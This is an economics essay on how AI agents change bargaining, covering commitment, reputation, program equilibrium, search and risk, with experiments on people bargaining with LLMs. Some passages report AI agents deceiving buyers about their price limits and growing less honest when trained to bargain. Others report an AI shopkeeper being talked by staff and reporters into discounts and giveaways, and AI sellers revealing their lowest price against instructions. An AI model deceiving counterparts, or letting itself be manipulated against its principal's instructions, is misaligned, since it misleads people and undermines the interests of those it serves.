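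An AI seems well suited to this job. A seller who haggles in person can't easily give up her power to say yes, and a human agent may take pity on the buyer. With an AI, she can put the limit in ordinary software that blocks any sale below 5,800, whatever the AI has promised in the conversation. She might also let the buyer's side inspect the AI's instructions. And a firm can use one set of instructions in thousands of deals, which makes it costly to give way even once.

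### What the buyer has to know

Like Schelling's bet, the limit works only if the other side knows about it. A secret instruction can't change what the buyer offers, so the seller has no reason to make it stricter than she would be in person.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that contracts outsiders can't see don't commit a principal if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to act in the principal's interest, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Secret contracts then lead to the same equilibrium outcomes as if the principals had bargained in person.

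Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. For example, a seller might motivate a human agent by paying him a commission only on the part of the price above 5,500. He would then gain nothing from a sale at 5,400 and might well refuse it, even though the seller would have accepted. A buyer who knows how such agents are usually paid can predict this refusal without seeing the contract. An AI needs no commission, so this accidental commitment is probably weaker for AI agents than for human ones.

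People seem to respond to agents more than this theory allows. In an experiment Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy reported in 2001, proposers in the ultimatum game could make their offers through a delegate. Proposers did better when they used one, even though they openly paid their delegates to make unfair offers. Delegation also mattered when responders couldn't see the delegate's contract, where theory predicts no effect. One explanation is that a third player makes the game feel more competitive. However, the delegates were people, and software may not have the same effect.

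A bargainer who can gain by delegating a decision can also gain by pretending to have delegated it. In an experiment reported in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could hand the decision to a third party, or make it themselves and claim that the third party had made it. Responders couldn't check, and a significant number of proposers lied. The van's seller could likewise blame a strict AI for a limit that she could change at any time.

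An AI seller's own claim about its limit is also weak evidence. In one negotiation in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an AI seller that could have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. Training agents to earn more from bargaining made them stronger negotiators but less honest. The buyer therefore needs proof from someone else, such as a marketplace that displays the seller's limit and enforces it.

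Even a genuine limit may not last. Suppose the buyer refuses to pay 5,800 and asks the agent to pass on an offer of 5,500. The seller would rather have 5,500 than no sale, and she can rewrite the instruction in a minute. A seller who uses a human agent has the same problem, but an AI's instructions are quicker to change. The limit commits her only if the buyer can't get a message to her in time, or if changing it would leave her worse off than losing the sale.

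### One policy in thousands of deals

Changing the limit could be expensive for a firm that sells thousands of vans, because later buyers may hear that it gave way. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that this player will always use the strategy it would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg proved that a patient enough player then earns at least about as much as if it had made that commitment.

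We can see why in the game where both sides write down their demands at the same time. Suppose the firm can demand 900 or 500 of each 1,000 surplus, and each buyer can demand 100 or 500. A buyer who demands 100 is sure to get it. If he demands 500, he gets it only if the firm also demands 500, and otherwise gets nothing. So he will demand 500 only if he thinks the firm is less than 80% likely to demand 900.

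At first, buyers think there is a 1% chance that the firm's AI can only ever demand 900. Now suppose a buyer who thought 900 less than 80% likely sees the AI demand it. The probability that the AI is committed then rises to at least 1.25 times its previous value. As in Myerson's result, this can't go on forever. After twenty such surprises the probability is about 87%, and one more would take it past 100%, so at most 20 buyers will ever hold out for 500. In the general proof, which Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, sets out, the number of such doubters is at most

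ln μ / ln π

where μ is the probability of commitment at the start and π is the probability of firmness at which an opponent gives in.

The firm may lose up to 20 sales, but it gains 900 from each of the rest. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often it sells. A firm that sells one van a week and discounts at 5% a year values a gain from the next sale at about 99.9% of the same gain today, so it can count on the equivalent of at least 882 per sale. At the same discount rate, someone who sells a van every two years values the next gain at about 90%, and can count on only 109 per sale.

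The firm's AI doesn't have to be truly committed for this to work. Suppose the firm gave way to one buyer and every later buyer then held out for 500. The firm would gain 500 on the sale it saved but lose 400 on each later one. For the firm with weekly sales, those losses have a present value of about 400,000. A person buying a single van has no later deals to protect, so he can't make the same threat.

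But Levine and Fudenberg warn that the result has to change when the players don't move simultaneously, as in most haggling. Opponents may then be unable to tell one strategy from another. For instance, if buyers who expect a tough negotiation never make an offer, nobody learns whether the AI would have refused one. Buyers also need to see how earlier deals went, but firms usually keep negotiated prices private. If each buyer can see only the firm's last few deals, even a very patient firm may fail to build a reputation.

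Shops with fixed prices get much the same benefit without any AI. An AI makes it easier to apply a uniform policy to negotiated prices, since a hundred salespeople would each make their own exceptions. But if one buyer finds an argument that gets a discount, other buyers can use it too.

### Programs that can read each other

If both sides use AI agents, each agent might be able to read the other's instructions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) recounts that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player commits to a computer program, and the programs can inspect each other before they act.

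Suppose two programs are dividing 1,000, and each can either share or grab. The table shows what they earn, with the seller's amount first.

| | Buyer shares | Buyer grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Seller shares | 500, 500 | 100, 800 |
| Seller grabs | 800, 100 | 200, 200 |

If neither side can see the other's program, each does better by grabbing, whatever the other does, so they get 200 each and waste 600. But suppose the programs can read each other, and each side submits one with the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise grab". The two programs match, so both share and each side earns 500. If the buyer submitted any other program, the seller's would grab, and the buyer would get at most 200. The same holds for the seller, so neither can gain by switching. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* applies the same reasoning to delegates whose instructions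 the other side can observe.

Reading each other's programs can prevent waste, but it doesn't determine who gets more. Both could instead submit a program under which, if the texts match, the buyer always shares and the seller grabs half the time. The seller then earns 650 on average and the buyer 300. The buyer has no reason to submit a different program, because that would leave him with at most 200. Many other splits are possible for the same reason.

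#### Demands and fallbacks

The programs in this game act at the same time, and their owners also choose them at the same time. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* relaxes the assumption about the owners' choices. The model comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. Each AI reports a demand and a fallback policy, which is what it will do if they fail to agree, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If one demands 50% and the other 70%, and neither will lower its demand, each carries out its fallback policy.

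Before this, each AI can restrict its own program, for example by committing never to accept less than half. It can also make the program's actions depend on the other AI's program. In DiGiovanni's example, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. It would exploit a program that always concedes, but two copies of it could agree on an even split.

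An AI can also choose what to learn about the other side's commitments. If it expects the other side to rush into a large demand, it may avoid finding out whether that has happened, so that the demand can't influence it. Schelling described a similar advantage for a party that can't receive messages. But if both AIs do this, they may commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the AIs will predict each other correctly, so the model allows for such failures.

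When two commitments clash, the sides need not lose everything. In a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader proposes that each side claim 51%. Each side would destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for each point that its own share falls short of 51%. If both do this, each is left with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the resource. Without the extra half-point punishment, an AI could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a weak opponent, and lose nothing if the opponent turned out to be firm.

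#### What a person can verify

These theories are about AI systems facing each other, and DiGiovanni also assumes that every commitment is fully credible. A person can't read an AI's code before buying a van, and even an expert who inspects an LLM can't predict everything it will do. *Conditional Recall* adds that an owner may be able to modify a program after the other side has inspected it. The AI, in turn, can't see what the person has privately decided, so it can't make its demand depend on that decision.

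A person therefore mostly faces the simpler kind of commitment, a demand that the AI can't lower. To believe this, the person needs a trustworthy third party or a record of how the AI has treated other people. Without either, the person may assume that the AI is bluffing, and an AI that really can't lower its demand will then lose the deal.

### Talking an AI into a discount

Even an instruction that nobody changes is useless if the agent doesn't follow it. In *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff talked it into handing out discount codes, and it let many people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave things away, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount. It then announced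 that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suggests that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. For a later phase, the company upgraded the shopkeeper to newer models and added an AI "CEO", which banned profit margins below 50% and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shopkeeper gave away half as many items. But the CEO approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

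The CEO ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of the same weaknesses. Making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. Even so, Wall Street Journal reporters later persuaded a version of the shop to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The reporters were trying to trick the AI, probably harder than ordinary shoppers would, but a buyer who could save several hundred on a van also has a good reason to try.

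An AI may also forget its own rules. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that an AI managing a San Francisco shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written.

### Keeping a limit and keeping a demand

An agent that never sells below its owner's reservation price can still bargain badly. If the van's seller would accept as little as 5,000, an agent that always settles for 5,001 respects her limit but gives away almost the entire surplus. She gains from commitment only if the agent holds out for a much higher price.

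Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared people with four small OpenAI models in negotiations over a house. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers and used it to calculate a rigidity score,

1 − 1.32 / (|a|T)

where a measures how quickly the offers change and T is the number of turns. A score near 1 means that most of the movement came in one short burst, and a score near 0 is supposed to mean steady concessions. The table shows the results for negotiations in ordinary language.

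| Bargainers | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People typically agreed on a price in the middle. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the typical seller gained nothing. Sellers using three of the models often revealed their lowest price early, despite instructions not to. GPT-4o-mini still sold for $225,000 when its instructions described strong demand and no hurry to sell.

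The rigidity scores are less reliable than the prices as evidence of who held firm. Shah and colleagues interpret the near-zero score of GPT-4.1-mini's buyers as a sign that they were too eager to please. But those buyers typically offered about $225,000 and paid $225,000, so they had barely moved. The formula gives a low score to any nearly flat series of offers, including one from a buyer who refuses to move. GPT-4o-mini's sellers scored as more rigid than people but still conceded everything.

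#### Newer models

Shah and colleagues concluded that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only small models that are now old. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLMs, most of them leading models at the time, in 1,800 price negotiations each against a computer simulation with hidden limits. Seven models never broke their reservation price or any other hard rule, and the worst model broke one in about 2% of negotiations. In 600 of the negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides. Twelve models never agreed to a deal in these, and the other agreed to one.

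The models differed much more in what they earned above their limits. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured an average of 69% of the surplus, GPT-5.5 61% and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 52%. Doubao tended to compromise quickly, but it reliably kept to its limit when no deal was possible.

All 13 models also captured less of the surplus, by between 1 and 6 percentage points, when the simulation's messages gave clues to its real attitude than when they revealed little. Zhang and colleagues found that warm messages led the models to concede too much, and that pressure also disrupted their bargaining. The messages didn't affect which prices the simulation offered or accepted, so the models could have ignored the tone without losing a deal. The simulation didn't try to trick the models as Anthropic's staff did, so these results don't show that they would withstand a determined customer.

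Ordinary software can make up for some of this. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check on profits for weaker models, some of which often accepted loss-making contracts in their experiment. The seller could use the same kind of check to enforce her minimum of 5,800. The check would block the sale even if the buyer talked the AI into accepting 5,400.

Telling an AI to be tough seems to achieve little. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item, almost all of it because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who wanted the same didn't pay significantly less. A seller who wants her AI to hold out for more should therefore give it a figure, preferably one it can't change.

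### When the person commits too

The van's buyer could send an agent who has no authority to pay more than 5,300. If the seller's agent can't accept less than 5,800, the sale fails, although both owners would gain from a price of 5,500. As with Schelling's binding letters, it matters who commits first and whether the other side finds out in time. A firm usually has an advantage because it can set its AI's limits before a customer arrives. The customer can see the limit and give in, but the firm is unlikely to rewrite its policy for one person.

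In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, when both sides could commit, nearly all the students learned to ask for about half, and few deals failed. We can't assume the same of an AI with a fixed demand, because the students changed their commitments from one round to the next, whereas a firm may keep its AI's demand at 80% as long as enough customers pay. Compte and Jehiel's result implies that a customer who would do better elsewhere can resist this demand without making a commitment.

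A rule can protect a buyer without any AI. Suppose a city council may not pay more than an independent valuer's estimate, and the valuer puts the van at 5,400. The official buying it can't agree to 5,800, however persuasive the seller's AI is, and anyone can look up the rule. Schelling thought that a demand based on a principle is more convincing than one based on an arbitrary figure, and a published rule has that advantage too. The drawback is that the council will miss some vans that are worth more to it than the valuer's estimate.

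Individual buyers can also commit as a group. If one buyer refuses to pay 5,800, the firm loses one sale, but it could lose 1,000 sales if 1,000 buyers purchase only through an association that won't pay more than 5,500. The association will also return for future deals, so it has a reputation to protect and isn't the short-lived opponent that Levine and Fudenberg's result requires. The contest is then closer to Abreu and Gul's model, in which either side may be obstinate and patience helps decide who gives way. But a member who needs a van this week would rather pay 5,800 than wait, so the association has to stop its members from making their own deals.

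## Would an AI have better alternatives, or bear a failed deal more easily?

A bargainer can more easily refuse a poor offer if another deal is waiting, or if losing this one would do little harm. A bargainer with another deal still gets something if the talks fail, while one who simply tolerates failure well may get nothing but can bear that risk. An AI agent can improve its principal's alternatives by searching for them, but the principal's tolerance for failure depends mainly on how much they have at stake.

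### Twenty vans in view

Suppose the buyer is now the one using an AI agent. The seller has no other buyer, while the agent has found twenty other equally good vans at fixed prices. The two parties are equally patient, so without these vans the price would be 5,500.

By the outside option principle, another van affects this price only if buying it would leave the buyer more than 500 better off. A van that costs 5,700 would leave him 300 better off, so finding one, or even twenty, doesn't change the price. If one of the twenty costs 5,300 instead, the seller has to match that price, but the other nineteen still have no effect. A wider search helps only by raising the chance of finding a van that is cheap enough.

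The other van must also be one he could actually buy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes search on a platform, where an agent can compare everyone with almost no effort, from search in the real world. An agent can read a thousand listings in a minute, but some of those vans will already have been sold, and somebody still has to check the rest for rust.

It is also easy to count an alternative twice. If the buyer's limit is 6,000 only because a dealer sells equally good vans at that price, the dealer's van has already helped to determine the surplus, so it can't lower the price again.

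The vans at 5,700 do matter if the talks may end against the parties' will, for instance because someone else buys the seller's van first. If that risk is the main reason to settle, the buyer gains about 650 instead of 500, just as the seller did when she had a dealer's offer worth 300 to fall back on.

### Haggling with many sellers at once

Private sellers haggle too, and a person usually deals with them one at a time. A second seller then brings the buyer nothing extra, just as a second buyer brought the van's seller nothing unless the two buyers bid against each other. When two buyers do compete, how much the seller gains depends on the second buyer's limit, as Binmore and colleagues show. The same reasoning applies to one buyer and two sellers if everyone knows everyone else's limits and offers come quickly.

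Suppose a second seller would accept as little as 5,300. If the buyer can make an offer to both sellers at once and they must compete on price, he pays the first seller about 5,300 instead of 5,500. A second seller with a limit of 5,600 would make no difference, because even at her lowest price he would gain only 400, less than the 500 he gains by paying the first seller 5,500.

An AI agent could therefore make a second seller worth 200 to a buyer who would otherwise get nothing from that seller. But twenty private chats work like an auction only if the agent can prove to each seller what the others have offered.

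*Parallelism or Concession?* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) studies how many sellers an agent should contact at once. In its model, the agent sets one maximum price for all of them. Each seller accepts if this price is at least her limit, and there is no time for a second attempt. The table applies the model to a buyer who values a van at 6,000, when sellers' limits are spread evenly between 5,000 and 6,000 and contacting them costs nothing.

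| Sellers contacted | Best highest price | Chance of getting a van | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 | 50% | 250 |
| 5 | 5,301 | 83% | 582 |
| 10 | 5,213 | 91% | 715 |
| 50 | 5,076 | 98% | 906 |

With more sellers to try, the agent can offer each of them less and still be more likely to get a van. Xu and Zhu proved that the best price to offer never rises as the number of sellers grows, under fairly mild assumptions about how the sellers' limits vary.

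Each extra contact adds less than the one before, because it helps only if all the others refuse. Contacts also have costs, and two sellers may accept at once, leaving the agent with an agreement to cancel. Suppose the agent offers 5,300, which 30% of sellers would accept, and each contact costs 1. By Xu and Zhu's formula, it should contact 15 sellers if cancelling is free, but only 8 if each cancellation costs 50.

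These gains come from finding a seller with a low limit, so they would disappear if every seller had the same limit. The sellers in the model also can't make counter-offers, so the table is a better guide to buying from people who answer yes or no than from people who haggle.

### The chance of meeting someone else

In a large market, neither party can be sure when it will meet another partner. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1985), in *Equilibrium in a Market with Sequential Bargaining*, built this uncertainty into the bargaining itself. Each day, a seller has a probability s of meeting a new buyer, and a buyer has a probability b of meeting a new seller. Anyone who meets a new partner drops the old one. In each pair, chance decides who makes that day's offer. If a day's delay costs very little, the seller's share of the surplus approaches

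s / (s + b)

With s at 0.1 and b at 0.4, the seller gets a fifth of the surplus and the price is 5,200. If either party refuses an offer, both have to wait at least a day, and one may lose the other to someone new. On average, a refusal delays the seller's eventual deal by 4.6 days and the buyer's by only 1.15 days. At that price she gets 200 and he gets 800, so they lose the same amount from these delays.

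Finding partners four times as fast may not win an AI's principal most of the surplus. Every meeting involves one buyer and one seller, so if all buyers search faster, sellers meet buyers more often too. Binmore and colleagues show that in the simplest version of the model, the seller's share is the number of buyers divided by the total number of buyers and sellers. If a seller meets a buyer with probability 0.1 and a buyer meets a seller with probability 0.4, there are four sellers for every buyer, and faster search doesn't change that ratio.

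If only one buyer has an AI, the sellers he meets can wait for another buyer. Suppose there are as many buyers as sellers, each has a 0.1 chance of a meeting per day, and the usual price is 5,500. An agent that raises one buyer's chance to 0.4 barely lowers his price if sellers lose almost nothing by waiting. Even if each day's delay reduced everyone's gain by 1%, his price would fall by only about 33 in an extension of the model to this case.

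Rubinstein and Wolinsky assume that new traders replace those who leave. Binmore and Herrero study a market that nobody joins after the start, and find that the scarcer side takes the entire surplus as search becomes quick. If vans were scarce in such a market, the buyers' AI agents could help the sellers by speeding up search.

### Fear of losing the deal

A party with no alternative can still bargain hard if it isn't afraid of the deal failing. Muthoo explains that the more risk-averse party is keener to avoid a breakdown, so the other can demand more.

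In Nash's solution, the fear appears in the utilities. Suppose the van's seller is a firm that cares only about its average gain, which economists call being risk-neutral. The buyer's utility is the square root of his gain, so a certain 250 is as good to him as a coin toss between 1,000 and nothing. If x is his gain, the solution maximises

√x × (1,000 − x)

An even split gives a product of about 11,180, but the product peaks at about 12,172, when x is 333. The buyer therefore gets one third of the surplus and pays 5,667, even though the firm is no more patient than he is and has no better alternative.

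*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) uses a condition that makes the reason clearer. At Nash's solution, one more unit of money would raise both parties' utility by the same proportion. At an even split, it would raise the buyer's by 0.1% and the firm's by 0.2%. To gain that unit, the buyer would accept a risk of losing the deal of at most 1 in 1,000, and the firm at most 2 in 1,000. The firm can therefore press for more until it has twice as much as the buyer.

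One third is probably far too low for a van, because the calculation assumes the buyer owns nothing else. If he has savings of 50,000 and his utility is the square root of his total wealth, he gets 499, just under half the surplus. If the surplus were 100,000, perhaps on a house, the same buyer would get about 46%. On this account, fear of failure greatly reduces a person's share only when the deal is large compared with everything else they have.

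Theorists also disagree about which kinds of caution weaken a bargainer. Rausser and Simon show that someone can be more cautious than another person about almost every gamble and still be the tougher bargainer. In Nash's solution, the caution that matters is about gambles that could end in breakdown or something nearly as bad.

In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) find it odd that caution should affect a deal that contains no risk. They replaced the usual theory of utility with Menahem Yaari's, which separates attitude to risk from the value placed on extra money. Under Yaari's theory, if both parties dislike risk, how much they dislike it has no effect on Nash's split. But Volij and Winter got very different results from a model in which the talks may break down, where fear of failure seems most relevant.

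Caution can even help if the deal itself is risky, according to a 1982 result by Roth and Rothblum that Volij and Winter cite. If the van may have a hidden fault, a cautious buyer may need a lower price before he will buy it.

### A thousand deals or one

Suppose a bargainer can take 500 for certain or hold out for 700, with a one-in-five chance of losing the deal. Holding out brings 560 on average. The buyer with square-root utility would still take the 500, because the gamble is worth only as much to him as a certain 448.

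A firm with 1,000 such deals would hold out. It would lose about 200 of them, but its average gain per deal would very probably be between 542 and 578. The firm doesn't need to be more willing to take risks than the buyer, because chance has little effect on the average over so many deals.

This advantage comes from making many deals, so a large firm with human negotiators has it too. An AI adds to it modestly by making small deals cheap enough to negotiate, which lets the firm spread its risk over more of them. It also has no monthly sales bonus, which may make a salesperson as afraid of losing a deal as the customer is.

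The failures even out only if they are mostly independent. If the same AI handles all 1,000 deals, a mistake about how far customers can be pushed could ruin hundreds of them at once. Even a risk-neutral firm can ask for too much. If a demand for 800 fails 40% of the time, the firm averages 480 and would do better to accept 500. Rasmusen builds a bargaining model around this risk, in which whoever has the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

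### Large firms and their customers

Both advantages seem to favour big companies. *Game Over* (Eidenmüller, 2024) argues that automated negotiation will let these companies take most of the surplus. It first considers a more hopeful possibility, that AI tools could make it harder to lie about one's alternatives and cheaper to negotiate, so that both sides see the range of possible prices and quickly split the difference.

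He doubts that this will happen, because the best tools won't be available to everyone. A large business can spread the cost of a specialised system over many deals, train it on its own records and hire experts to run it. The business can automate its search for alternatives, and may also be able to make the other side's alternatives worse. Its customers and suppliers would then face scripted, take-it-or-leave-it offers.

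His main example is Walmart, whose international division used a chatbot from the firm Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts. The chatbot sought discounts for early payment, or more time to pay. In return, suppliers could get a notice period of 30, 60 or 90 days in place of Walmart's right to end their contract immediately. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers that took part. The savings averaged 1.5% of the spending under negotiation, and payment terms rose to an average of 35 days.

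Walmart could easily bear failed deals because it had more than 100,000 supplier contracts. But its savings of 1.5% were far less than the whole surplus, and it was a dominant buyer long before it used a chatbot. The example is better evidence that automation makes small negotiations worthwhile than that it gets the buyer better terms.

Eidenmüller's claim that a better-informed party can take almost everything also needs more support. He cites Levine and Fudenberg's work on reputation, in which a firm has an advantage because the other side is unsure whether it is committed. A firm that knows a customer's limit knows how far it could push, but not how to make the customer give way. In Rubinstein's game, both parties know everything about each other and still share the surplus.

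Customers can use AI to search as well. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes ChatGPT's agent mode and Amazon's Rufus as tools that already take over complex searches and comparisons. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests that agents could increase competition among sellers by making search easier. A person who has only ever contacted one seller may gain more from this than a firm whose purchasing department already compares suppliers.

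Not every agent will use the information well. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reports earlier research in which negotiating agents differed greatly in performance and some overspent. Deng's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is a registered field experiment that could separate the value of information from the value of skilled haggling. It assigns 2,000 contacts with real sellers on Xianyu to four equal groups. In one group, people bargain alone. In the other three, an AI gives them information only, information plus messages they must send unchanged, or information plus messages they can edit. The February 2026 registration lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results.

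### When there is no other deal to make

The value of search depends on how easily one item can replace another. If a buyer wants the camper van his grandparents owned, an agent that finds fifty similar ones has not improved his alternatives. The seller may gain if her own AI finds a second person who wants that van.

A principal may also need a deal too badly to risk losing it. Xu and Zhu's buyer is a platform that has already taken a customer's order and loses money if it can't deliver. If failing to get a van would cost it 600 and there is only one seller, the best limit to set on what it will pay rises from 5,500 to 5,800. With five sellers, the limit rises only from 5,301 to 5,379, because the platform no longer depends on any one of them.

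Having thousands of other deals does little to help a firm bear the failure of one that they all depend on. A delivery company can easily bear a failed purchase of one van, but not the loss of the only warehouse near its customers. If the warehouse's owner has other tenants waiting, she is in the stronger position, even if an AI negotiates for the company and she negotiates for herself.

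## What happens when people bargain with machines

People often refuse a low offer even when refusing loses them money, which makes greedy offers risky. An AI would run the same risk only if people were as willing to refuse a machine as they are to refuse a person. They might refuse a machine less often if software doesn't make them angry or they see no point in punishing it, or more often because it has no feelings to hurt.

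### A three-round game against GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 78 students in Osaka. The students played Ochs and Roth's three-round game, in which two players divide 100 points and have discount factors of 0.6 and 0.4. If both cared only about points, the first player would offer 16, and the other would accept at once.

Each student played ten games in one of three conditions, with 26 students in each:

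- Some bargained with each other.
- Some bargained with GPT-5.4, an LLM from OpenAI, whose points went to nobody.
- Some bargained with GPT-5.4 when its points could become another student's pay. Each student in this condition had an even chance of receiving money for their own points or for the points that the AI had earned against somebody else.

The students knew which model they faced. Its instructions explained the rules and told it to earn as many points as possible. It could remember earlier rounds of the same game, but not earlier games.

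| | Against a person | Against an AI | Against an AI whose points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by students | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among students' 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Students' acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Student's average earnings when going first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Student's average earnings when going second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
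| Games that ended without a deal | 8% | 2% | 0% |

Students offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other and proposed an equal split a third as often. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that people care less about being fair to a machine.

But a student who cared only about points would have offered the AI about as much. In a separate exercise, Fu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to respond 100 times to every possible offer. It accepted 24 points 30% of the time, 30 points 62% of the time, 34 points 84% of the time and 38 points 98% of the time. When it refused, it usually offered the first player 60 points in the next round, which would be worth 36. If we assume the first player accepts this counteroffer, an opening offer of 24 earns the first player about 48 points on average, an offer of 30 about 57, and an offer of 34 or 38 about 61. The students' average offer of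 38.2 was therefore close to the most profitable one.

The AI's refusals made little sense for an agent told to earn points. If it turned down 30 points and asked to keep 40 a round later, those 40 would be worth only 16 to it. After 40 of its 41 refusals, it asked for an amount worth less to it than the offer it had just turned down, as most of Ochs and Roth's subjects did when they refused.

#### Why the AI offered 40

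When the AI went first and its points went to nobody, it offered 40 in 128 of 130 games. Fu and colleagues later asked it 260 times for an opening offer and its reasons. It chose 40 in 75% of cases and the equilibrium offer of 16 in 10%. Its explanations were mostly about strategy and rarely mentioned fairness. A typical explanation was that the other player could get at most 16 by waiting, so 17 would be enough, but 40 would make accepting attractive.

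The model reached the correct figure of 16 by coincidence. It calculated what all 100 points would be worth to the other player in round three, although in theory that player would get nothing in that round.

The second player can't gain points by refusing an offer of 40, but students refused about one in seven of the AI's offers when its points went to nobody. They then asked to keep 81 points on average, worth about 32 to them, and left the AI points worth about 12. They apparently weren't just trying to equalize the outcome, though there were only 18 such cases.

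Refusals like these probably make an offer of 16 unprofitable for the AI. If 86% of people accept 40, the AI averages about 52 points from those deals alone. To earn as much by offering 16, it would need at least 61% of people to accept. Fehr and Schmidt estimate that only about 30% of people would accept so little from another person.

But the AI almost never tried an offer between 16 and 40, so we don't know how much less it could have offered. It also couldn't learn from one game to the next that most people accept 40. A firm's AI could record which offers people accept and gradually lower its own until refusals lost the firm more than the lower offers saved.

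#### Did the students lose by facing an AI?

Across both roles, students earned an average of 46.5 points per game against the AI and 44.7 against each other. They did better against the AI partly because fewer of those games ended without a deal. Students who went second did slightly worse against the AI, but those who went first did considerably better.

Students who faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who faced people, and fewer said they had retaliated against unfair offers. At first, they still refused offers about as often. In the last five games, however, students were more likely to accept an unfair offer from the AI than from a person. People who deal with machines regularly may therefore become more willing to accept unfair offers, although the evidence comes from half the games in a small experiment.

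Before playing, students also predicted what people and the AI would offer. Those who overestimated what people would offer were more willing to refuse an unfair offer. Overestimating the AI's offers had no clear effect. Students may have judged the AI's offers by what they expected from a person.

### When the AI's gains go to somebody

The condition in which the AI's points could go to a person most resembles commercial bargaining, because a shop's AI bargains for the shop, and a customer who refuses its offer costs the shop money. Fu and colleagues mention the clothing retailer ASOS, which has used a bot called Nibble to haggle with customers.

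In this condition, students accepted 98% of the AI's unfair offers. They refused three of its 130 opening offers, compared with 18 when nobody received the AI's points.

A dislike of being behind would predict the opposite. If the AI's points go to nobody, accepting 40 leaves no other person ahead. If they may go to another student, accepting can put that student ahead, so refusals should become more common. Students also gave up less on average by refusing in this condition, because their own points counted only half the time.

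Fu and colleagues suggest that students held back from refusing offers because a refusal could now hurt a person who had not made the offer, and punishing that person would be pointless. But when students went first, they offered the AI about the same in both conditions. Afterwards, 24 of the 26 said they had known that the AI's points could affect someone else's pay, but 15 said this had not influenced them much.

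Customers might therefore refuse a firm's AI less often if they see that a person, such as a salesperson on commission, depends on what the AI earns. But a firm also chooses its AI's instructions, so customers may blame the firm for a greedy offer in a way that students would not blame a fellow student. Some customers might also enjoy costing a large company money. The 98% is therefore probably too high a forecast for a company's AI.

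### Do people refuse machines more or less often?

Other experiments have produced different results. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an ultimatum game by Sanfey and colleagues in which people refused unequal offers from a person more often than from a computer. They still refused many of the computer's offers, although no other person would have received the rest of the money.

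Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining* (2024), found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. Whether the algorithm imitated people or maximised its own gains made no difference, and neither did explaining how it worked. People were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings benefited a human. In Osaka, however, students refused less often when a human benefited, and so gave up less.

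In a repeated ultimatum game run by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) and summarised by Fu and colleagues, people were more likely to refuse an AI's offer than a person's when it left them behind, and less likely when it left them ahead. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, they minded being behind more, and being ahead less, when the other player was a machine.

The low offers in Osaka were not very low, which may explain part of the disagreement. Almost all of the AI's offers were 40, so we can infer little from the similar acceptance rates of 85% and 86% about how people would react to an AI's offer of 20.

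The evidence that people give machines less is more consistent. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) found that proposers in a one-shot ultimatum game offered less when an LLM made the responder's decision, which matches the lower offers in Osaka.

People can also refuse to deal with a machine at all. In *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), responders in an ultimatum game could choose their opponent, and many preferred a human to an autonomous AI even when that cost them money. A van dealer whose AI bargains hard could lose such customers before it makes them an offer, if another dealer still has people do the bargaining.

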